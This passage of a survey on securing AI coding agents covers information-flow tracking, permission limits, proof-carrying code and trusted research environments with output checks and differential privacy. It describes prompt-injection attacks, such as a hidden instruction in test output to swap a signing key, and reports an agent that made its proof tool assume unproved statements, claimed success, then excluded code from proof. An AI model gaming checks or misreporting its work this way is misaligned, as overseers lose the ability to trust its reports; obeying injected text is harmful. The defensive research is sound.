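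Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Tracking is difficult in general because an interpreter follows only the steps a program takes, and a skipped step can also reveal something about the data. CaMeL has no proof of noninterference that would rule such gaps out. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and gave a computer-checked proof that a form of noninterference holds for every program in it, including programs that have a model write more code and then run it. Because models answer partly at random, the theorem compares the probabilities of what an observer sees instead of single outcomes.

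They also tested an agent written in LLMbda on a set of simulated banking tasks, where it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. Those checks halved CaMeL's score, so strict tracking can stop an agent from completing tasks when a system applies it in the wrong places.

CaMeL applies its policies while the program runs, so a long task may fail near the end. Nikolaou and colleagues add an earlier check that examines the whole program before it uses any tool. The check can enforce rules about the order of events, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. If the program breaks a rule, the privileged model receives an example of the violation and can try again. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

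### Checking the request or its effects

TACIT and CaMeL work only on programs in their own restricted languages, but coding agents run commands in whatever languages a project uses. CapScope and Flowsh apply their rules from outside the program. CapScope checks what an agent asks to do, and Flowsh checks what the resulting command does.

In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) tested CapScope on a team of agents that repairs software. One agent coordinates, one runs the tests, one edits the code, and one reruns the tests. Before any agent opens a file, a model predicts which permissions the whole task will need, using only the user's request and the names of the project's files. The harness turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit. Each agent receives only part of the permissions within that limit, and the harness checks every tool call against the permissions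 of the agent that made it.

Suppose the output of a test contains a hidden instruction to replace a signing key in the source code. The agent that runs the tests may try to follow it, but the harness blocks the edit because that agent has no permission to change source code. A single policy for the whole team of agents couldn't block the edit, because it would have to let the agent that makes the repair change source code.

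Flowsh, by Kim and colleagues, runs each shell command in a sandbox and gives the command a label that combines everything it may have learned:

label of the command = label of the agent ⊔ labels of the files it opened ⊔ labels of the sites it contacted

A monitor in the operating system's kernel records which files the command and its child processes open, whatever language they are written in. Flowsh holds back changes to files until the command ends, then applies them if the label permits. It has to check network requests before they leave, since nobody can recall them. If a rule blocks an action the task needs, a person can approve it.

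Flowsh also stores labels with the files. If a billing program copied addresses into a log, the log would carry the same restrictions as the customer records, and so would anything a later command made from it. With Roy's compiler, every error message would get the label of the protected source files, whether or not it quoted them.

| | CapScope | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Where it enforces the rule | In the harness, before each tool call | Around each shell command, on its file changes and network requests |
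| Basis for the decision | Permissions of the agent making the call | Labels of everything the command read |
| Test tasks | Five small Python repairs | 17 office tasks and 89 shell tasks from Terminal-Bench |
| Successful attacks | 3 of 75 runs, compared with 47 of 75 with no policy | 0 of 40 runs, compared with 51 of 51 with no restrictions |
| Tasks completed | 68 of 75, compared with 72 of 75 | 59% of office tasks and 62% of shell tasks, compared with 94% and 78% |
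| Time | 316 seconds on average, compared with 145 | 17% to 34% longer |

The Flowsh figures for attacks and tasks come from runs with nobody available to approve actions. With an ideal approver, Flowsh completed 88% of the office tasks and 68% of the shell tasks. It asked for approval 1.2 times per completed office task, versus 6.7 for a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it couldn't guarantee. Real approvers make mistakes, and Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users accept about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether people decide better when Flowsh shows them where the data came from.

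The two sets of attack results aren't directly comparable. The CapScope runs used one small model, qwen3.5-flash, which tried to carry out the injected action in 34 of its 75 runs under CapScope. A model that followed injected instructions less often would have needed the protection less often. Kim and colleagues assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model's output as soon as it read the hostile text, so Flowsh's result depends much less on which model is used.

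Bouras and colleagues also tested a deny list of familiar dangers. It made almost no difference because the injected actions were ordinary edits and commands. The attack succeeded in 46 of 75 runs with the list and 47 without it. A policy tailored to the task but shared by the whole team reduced the number of successful attacks to 33.

CapScope doesn't control what an allowed command runs. An agent with permission to run tests can run any code that the tests load, including code that another agent has just written. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, CapScope limits each agent's permissions but leaves much of its authority in place. Bouras and colleagues say CapScope isn't a way to keep data confidential and needs a sandbox as well. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a system that applies the agent's own policy to every program the agent starts. Two of 74 test attacks succeeded against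 this system, both by hiding a secret in traffic to a permitted address.

Flowsh covers the programs that a command starts, but its tested settings rely on the model being trustworthy. They let a command send secret data anywhere as long as everything that influenced the command came from trusted sources. This prevents an outsider from stealing the data through a prompt injection, but it wouldn't stop a billing job from leaking the data if a careless agent had written the job without outside influence. Kim and colleagues say that removing this exception would cover a model's own mistakes and backdoors but would require more approvals and leave fewer tasks completed. They didn't test that version.

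The stricter version would work poorly for the billing job anyway. Flowsh gives one label to everything a command produces, so once the job had read all 20,000 records, it couldn't send even a correct invoice to Ms Smith without approval. Telling her invoice apart from a mixture of other people's data requires tracking data inside the program, as TACIT and CaMeL do.

### Proof-carrying code

A compiler like Scala's can enforce only the rules that its types express. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed a more general method called proof-carrying code, in which a program's author supplies a mathematical proof that the program obeys a stated rule. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) sums up the principle as "do not trust the producer; check its evidence".

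The owner of the machine publishes a safety rule, for example that a program may read only a certain area of memory. The author writes the program and a proof that it follows the rule. When both arrive, the owner's software works out from the program what the proof must show, then checks each step of the proof. If the proof is valid, the program can run without further checks for that rule. An attacker who alters the program on the way cannot make it break the rule undetected, because either the proof no longer fits the program or the altered program still follows the rule.

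With proof-carrying code, the owner needs to trust only the checker and the rule. This suits an AI author well, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Checking a proof is quick and mechanical, but finding one used to take experts so long that few companies tried.

AI has made finding proofs much easier. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write security software in SPARK, a language designed for automatic proof. The agents produced most of about 78,000 lines, including programs for encryption and secure messaging. The proof tool broke the requirements into 49,280 statements and proved them all. Philipp gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs for the agents. One encryption component took about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a similar one. Philipp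 estimates the overall saving at 20 to 40 times, based only on that comparison.

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Code proved part of a compiler correct, guided by people who wrote none of the formal proof themselves. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that a general coding agent proved every statement it was given from an expert-level library, without expert help. For a small, critical component, the work of writing a proof is no longer a strong reason to go without one.

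The hard part is now stating the right property. Most of the programs in Philipp's collection have proofs only that they won't fail in certain ways while running, such as by reading outside their memory, which doesn't show that they compute the right answer. In one case, an agent swapped two fields when deriving the keys for a remote login program. The tool still proved every statement it had, because nobody had stated the order of the fields as a property to prove. The first encrypted message then failed against a standard program.

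In another case, the agent wrote a routine that was correct only for the smallest version of an encryption scheme. Published test values for the larger versions exposed the mistake. Timing leaks needed separate tests.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can pass a proof checker even when little has been proved about it. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 solve short programming problems using an existing method based on Dafny, another language for proofs. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of those had a proof that referred to the written specification. Almost 95% didn't state any required result. The method's example prompt hadn't asked for one, so the finding is a criticism of the 99.1% figure more than of the model. The researchers' own system requires each proof to refer to the specification, but 11% to 15% of its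 verified programs still failed hidden tests.

An agent may also weaken the property when it can't prove the original. In Philipp's project, an agent told the proof tool to assume the statements it couldn't prove, and then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began excluding code from the proof. Philipp couldn't ban that automatically, because some code has to be excluded for legitimate reasons, so a person had to check. *MAGS* (2026) describes a safer arrangement in which agents write the code but can't change the safety rules, similar to proof-carrying code, where the machine's owner sets the rule.

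Security rules are good candidates for freezing because they seldom change when a program gets a new feature. Noninterference is one such rule. *Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security* notes that researchers produced a machine-checked proof of a version of it for the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *Formalization of security* (2026) describes a tool that produces certificates of correct information flow for programs in SPARK, the language Philipp's agents used.

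The billing company could use a frozen rule in the same way. It could require a proof that nothing in the job's log depends on customers' records, and this rule would stay the same when the agent added a late fee. It could also require a proof that no invoice exceeds the customer's monthly total by more than £15. An agent could satisfy both rules with code that charges the fee to every customer, even those who paid on time, unless someone had also written down who should pay it.

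## Running code on data its author never sees

The owner of private data can also let outsiders submit programs, run those programs itself, and return only results that somebody has checked. Medical researchers and statistical offices have worked this way for decades. A strict example is OpenSAFELY, a platform for studying the patient records kept by family doctors (GPs) in England. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford leads its software development, and NHS England controls the data.

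Most secure research services, known as trusted research environments, remove patients' names and let approved researchers work with individual records on a remote desktop. *OpenSAFELY* (Nab, Schaffer and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform whose users see only the results of their analysis, not the database or the dataset their own code extracts from it. The platform doesn't rely on removing names, because someone misusing the records could still find a celebrity's entire history by searching for facts that are already public.

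### From dummy data to a released result

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether asthma patients who take a certain drug are hospitalized less often. The researcher writes a query that selects the patients and the facts needed about each one. OpenSAFELY's tools use the query to generate dummy data, invented rows with the same structure as the real dataset. The researcher then writes the analysis and tests it on the dummy rows until it runs without errors.

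OpenSAFELY packages the finished code and runs it on the real records, which stay in the data centre of the company that already holds them. The researcher can view the resulting tables, graphs and log files in Airlock, a tool inside the secure environment. To take any files out, the researcher has to request their release, and at least two trained people check them first.

OpenSAFELY creates its dummy data independently of patients' records, whereas synthetic data usually imitates a real dataset. The dummy data therefore contains no trace of any patient. Code written on it can't contain patients' details either, so researchers can publish the code without anyone checking it for such details first. UK Biobank, which holds health data on about half a million volunteers, lets researchers work with individual records, and some of that data could end up in their code. Since 30 April 2026, UK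 Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to check new files with a special tool before posting code on GitHub.

The drawback is that dummy data doesn't reproduce the relationships between variables in real records. In the asthma study, a test on dummy rows can show that the program runs, but not that its answer is plausible. Nab and colleagues add that researchers can't use dummy data to find out whether a study is feasible, for example whether enough patients take the drug. Real records are also messy. If some of them lack a date that every dummy row contains, the program may fail, or miscount without raising an error, only when it runs on the real data. When asked whether this made debugging harder, speakers answered "Not harder, slower", according to the RSE TRE Community's *OpenSAFELY community presentation/discussion notes* (2023).

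Researchers who can't see the data their code runs on can't browse the records out of curiosity or to look up a neighbour, but they also can't open a record for a legitimate reason, such as finding out why a result looks odd.

OpenSAFELY's public *Logs* record every run, including the user's name, the project, the time and whether the run succeeded. Researchers must publish their code when they share their results, and no later than 12 months after first running it on real data. The log makes misuse easier to trace and so riskier for the person responsible, though it can't stop a harmful program. It also discourages researchers from trying one hypothesis after another until something looks significant. Researchers give up some control over their methods, and OpenSAFELY acknowledges that some worry about getting credit for their work.

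Nab and colleagues found that all 59 completed papers from the platform had shared their code, whereas fewer than 0.5% of medical papers in general do. Jamie Cummins (2026), a visiting researcher at the Bennett Institute, used this shared code to test CodeBot, a prototype AI tool that looks for differences between the analysis a paper describes and the one its code performs.

### Checking what comes out

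A program that can read a dataset can copy any of it into its results, so withholding the records from the program's author achieves little unless something also limits the output. OpenSAFELY starts with simple limits, set out in its *Requesting release of research outputs*. A table may have at most 5,000 rows, and a file may be no larger than 16 MB. Researchers should normally request only final results, and may request error logs only in exceptional cases, after deleting any unnecessary data.

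The researcher explains what each file shows and what has been done to protect patients. The two checkers see the same results as the researcher, but not the underlying records. They approve each file, ask for changes or reject it.

Their most basic rule is a minimum cell size. If a table shows that one person in their twenties has heart disease, a reader may be able to work out who it is. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* therefore tells researchers to remove every count of seven or fewer and then round the rest to the nearest five. The limit used to be five, but counts of six and seven were then rounded to five, and since the true fives had been removed, readers could tell that a published five meant six or seven. Now the smallest published count is ten, which could stand for anything from eight to twelve.

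Other services use different limits. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* forbids any count below ten, including zero, in results from its linked health studies. The UK Data Service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026) sets a minimum of three for its less sensitive data and recommends ten when several results come from the same source. These numbers are conventions, and a count above the limit isn't necessarily safe. Any limit removes the most from studies of rare diseases and small groups.

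Checking also takes time. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022. Checkers answered 49% of them within two days and 91% within seven, though an answer could be a request for changes. In a sample of 75 reviews, about 55% took less than ten minutes and 95% less than half an hour, so most of the wait was for a checker to become free. Northern Ireland's health data service, HBS (2026), allows up to 20 working days to clear most final results.

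UK Biobank had no output checks until 2026. Its researchers analysed individual records on a cloud platform, under rules and technical controls meant to keep them from downloading those records, but they could download their results unscreened. In April 2026, three listings on a Chinese shopping site offered participants' data for sale. UK Biobank (2026) believes that nobody bought any. In two of the cases, the person who exported the data wasn't registered on the project and had used a colleague's account.

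UK Biobank closed the platform. Its chief executive, Collins, announced plans in *UKB-RAP* (2026) to reopen it in phases from September. Under the plan, there will be no downloads at first, a small manual checking service will start later in the year, and an automated one will follow by early 2027. UK Biobank's oversight committee expects output checks to prevent a repeat. These checks would very probably have caught the files, since a checker can easily recognise a table with a row for every participant.

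A checker is much less likely to notice data that a program has hidden in ordinary-looking results. OpenSAFELY describes its checks as a way to catch accidental releases, and the checkers can't compare a suspicious figure with the records. Masking, Lampson's remedy for the service's bill, doesn't help here, because nobody can dictate a result they don't yet know. Against a dishonest author, OpenSAFELY depends more on vetting its users and publishing their code.

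### How two harmless tables reveal one person

Suppose a health service publishes two tables on patients treated for depression in a small town. The first counts all of them, and the second leaves out anyone who moved to the town this year. The figures in this example are invented.

| Age | All patients | Without this year's newcomers | Difference | Both counts after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
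| 18 to 39 | 43 | 42 | 1 | 45 and 40 |
| 40 to 64 | 86 | 78 | 8 | 85 and 80 |
| 65 and over | 52 | 51 | 1 | 50 and 50 |

Every published count is far above seven, so each table passes the basic rule. But subtracting one table from the other shows that exactly one newcomer aged 18 to 39 is receiving treatment. A neighbour who knows that only one person of that age moved in this year can then work out that this person is receiving treatment.

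Rounding protects the newcomer in the oldest group, where both counts become 50 and the true difference could be anything from zero to four. But it fails to protect the one in the youngest group, because a published 45 means a true count of at least 43 and a published 40 means a true count of at most 42. At least one newcomer must be in treatment, and since the neighbour knows there is only one newcomer, they learn that this person is in treatment.

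OpenSAFELY's *Permitted outputs policy* makes this kind of inference harder by prohibiting the release of results that identify small areas or individual practices. OpenSAFELY at first recommended rounding only where checkers saw a risk from combining tables. It later made rounding a general requirement because, according to its *Updated output checking processes*, checkers can't consider everything already public or anticipate every future release.

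The same danger arises when a researcher corrects a study and runs it again. If the correction adds one diagnosis to the definition of a disease, the change in the count shows how many people have that diagnosis. OpenSAFELY warns that researchers may have to wait until enough patients have moved between practices before rerunning the study.

### Why accurate answers can't be unlimited

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that the problem extends well beyond pairs of tables. In their model, a database holds one secret yes or no for each of *n* people. An analyst can ask how many people in any group have a yes, and the database returns the count with a small error. They proved that if the errors are much smaller than √*n*, the analyst can reconstruct almost the entire database with a number of questions that grows only slightly faster than *n*.

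To see why, suppose the analyst has asked for counts in many random groups and now looks for a list of yeses and noes that fits all the answers. A list that is wrong about many people would give a clearly wrong count for at least some of the groups, so any list that fits must be right about nearly everyone.

For 10,000 patients, √*n* is 100. Rounding to the nearest five changes a count by at most two, and random groups are too large for a minimum cell size to remove. Neither rule would protect the patients from an analyst who could ask unlimited questions. OpenSAFELY's rules work as well as they do partly because its users ask few questions. The median project made two release requests, according to the Bennett Institute's figures. A checker would also surely ask why somebody wanted thousands of tables about random groups.

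### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, puts a number on how much an answer can reveal about one person. Let *M* be a procedure that computes an answer and adds random noise. It is ε-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

for every set of possible answers *S* and every pair of datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record. Adding or removing that person changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection.

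The health service can add random noise to its count of 43 patients aged 18 to 39 and publish, for example, 45 or 40. One person can change a count by at most one, so the service can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. At an epsilon of 0.5, the scale is 2. The chance that the noise exceeds *t* in either direction is then e^(−*t*/2), so about 95% of published counts will be within six of the true count.

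The factor e^0.5 is about 1.65, so if the neighbour thought there was a 50% chance that the newcomer was in treatment, seeing the noisy count could raise that estimate to at most 62%. Unlike the protection from rounding, this limit holds whatever the neighbour knows about the other patients.

Each further answer weakens the protection. Under basic composition, the simplest rule for combining answers, the epsilons add up, so twenty such counts have a total epsilon of 20 × 0.5 = 10. The factor becomes e^10, or about 22,000, and the guarantee would allow the neighbour's estimate to rise from 50% to 99.995%. This is a worst case, but the danger is real. For example, if the service answered the same question twenty times with fresh noise, the average of its answers would be within one of the true count nearly nine times out of ten.

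To keep the total at 0.5, the service would have to give each of the twenty counts an epsilon of 0.025. The noise would then have a scale of 40, and an answer could easily be wrong by 100. An error that size hardly matters for a count of 400,000 people, but it makes a count of 43 useless. Someone also has to decide the total in advance and refuse further questions once the answers have used up the total.

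OpenSAFELY's published rules rely on thresholds, rounding and human judgement instead. According to the Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023), checkers use the context researchers provide to decide whether a result is risky. This approach is more flexible than a fixed privacy budget, but nobody can calculate how much the releases reveal together. UK Biobank's committee has recommended research into re-identification risk and lists differential privacy among the measures to study.

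### When the author is a coding agent

OpenSAFELY's users are identifiable, trained people who could damage their reputations by misusing data. Penalties elsewhere can be harsher. The UK Data Service can cut off a researcher's access, and misuse of some official data can lead to a fine or prison. These penalties would do little to deter an AI model, so a company would have to hold the person who submits the agent's code responsible. The borrowed accounts at UK Biobank show that the named user isn't always the person using the account.

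Coding agents also work much faster than researchers. By late 2022, all of OpenSAFELY's projects together made a little over 40 release requests a month. An agent that tested its code on real data 40 times a day would make about that many requests daily. At ten minutes per review, each checker would spend nearly seven hours a day on that agent. If the company instead used differential privacy with an epsilon of 0.5 per run, the total epsilon under basic composition would reach 20 in one day.

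Debugging is especially risky because it consists of small changes and reruns. If an agent changes which customers get a late fee and counts them again, comparing the two counts can reveal information about one person.

The most useful error messages may quote private data, which is also a problem in Roy's trusted build service. OpenSAFELY's researchers can read their log files in Airlock without taking them out of the secure environment, but anything an agent reads leaves that environment if its model runs on another company's servers.

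Most of these problems disappear if the agent debugs on dummy data. It can run the billing code thousands of times on invented customers and read every error in full, without any waiting or checking. The company then needs to run the code on real records only after the agent has finished.

Some failures will still appear only when the code runs on the real data. Suppose the billing job stops because one old invoice has no due date. An employee with access to the log could add an invented invoice without a due date to the dummy data and ask the agent to make the new test pass. The agent would learn that such invoices exist, but nothing about the customer. Each new kind of failure takes some of the employee's time, though this work decreases as the dummy data includes more of the oddities in the real records.

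Unlike a research program, which produces statistics about groups, a billing job has to produce an invoice for each customer, and random noise in the total would make Ms Smith's invoice useless. The company can apply minimum counts, rounding or differential privacy to what it sends back to the agent, such as the number of overdue customers, but not to what it sends Ms Smith. If it uses differential privacy, it must add the noise with code that the agent can't edit and that limits how much one customer's record can change the result.

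### What research services allow AI to do

The rules that research services published or updated in 2026 mostly concern where data and models may go. The UK Data Service's guide of July 2026 forbids users to upload or process its data with online tools, including AI assistants, without written permission. The ban applies even if a company has its own version of an assistant and a promise that the data won't be kept. Tools that run entirely on the user's device and send nothing over the internet are exempt. The guide also warns that giving documentation, such as a questionnaire, to an unapproved tool could compromise the documentation's copyright. A coding agent might well need that documentation to write code without seeing the data. OpenSAFELY's documentation, by contrast, is public, so an agent can learn the structure of the tables from it.

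UK LLC's policy on AI models, updated in May 2026, bars researchers from bringing a trained model into its secure environment or taking any model out, though UK LLC expects to broaden what they may bring in. The ban on exports addresses a known risk. In 2017, Congzheng Song, Thomas Ristenpart and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who wrote a model's training code could extract the training data through the finished model, without ever having seen the data. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted methods policy* goes further by forbidding studies from running neural networks or large language models on its data.

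These restrictions don't depend on who wrote the analysis code. A researcher could have a coding agent use OpenSAFELY's dummy data to write an ordinary statistical program that uses none of the forbidden methods. The program would then go through the same logging and output checks, under the researcher's name, as one the researcher had written by hand.

Some researchers want AI closer to the data. In a guest post for DARE UK, a programme that develops secure research environments, researchers from University College London describe testing whether locally run models can help prepare data for analysis, one of the slowest parts of their work. A model inside the secure environment could read full error messages without sending them to an outside company. But it could also see patients' records, so the environment would have to control what the model wrote as well as what its programs produced.
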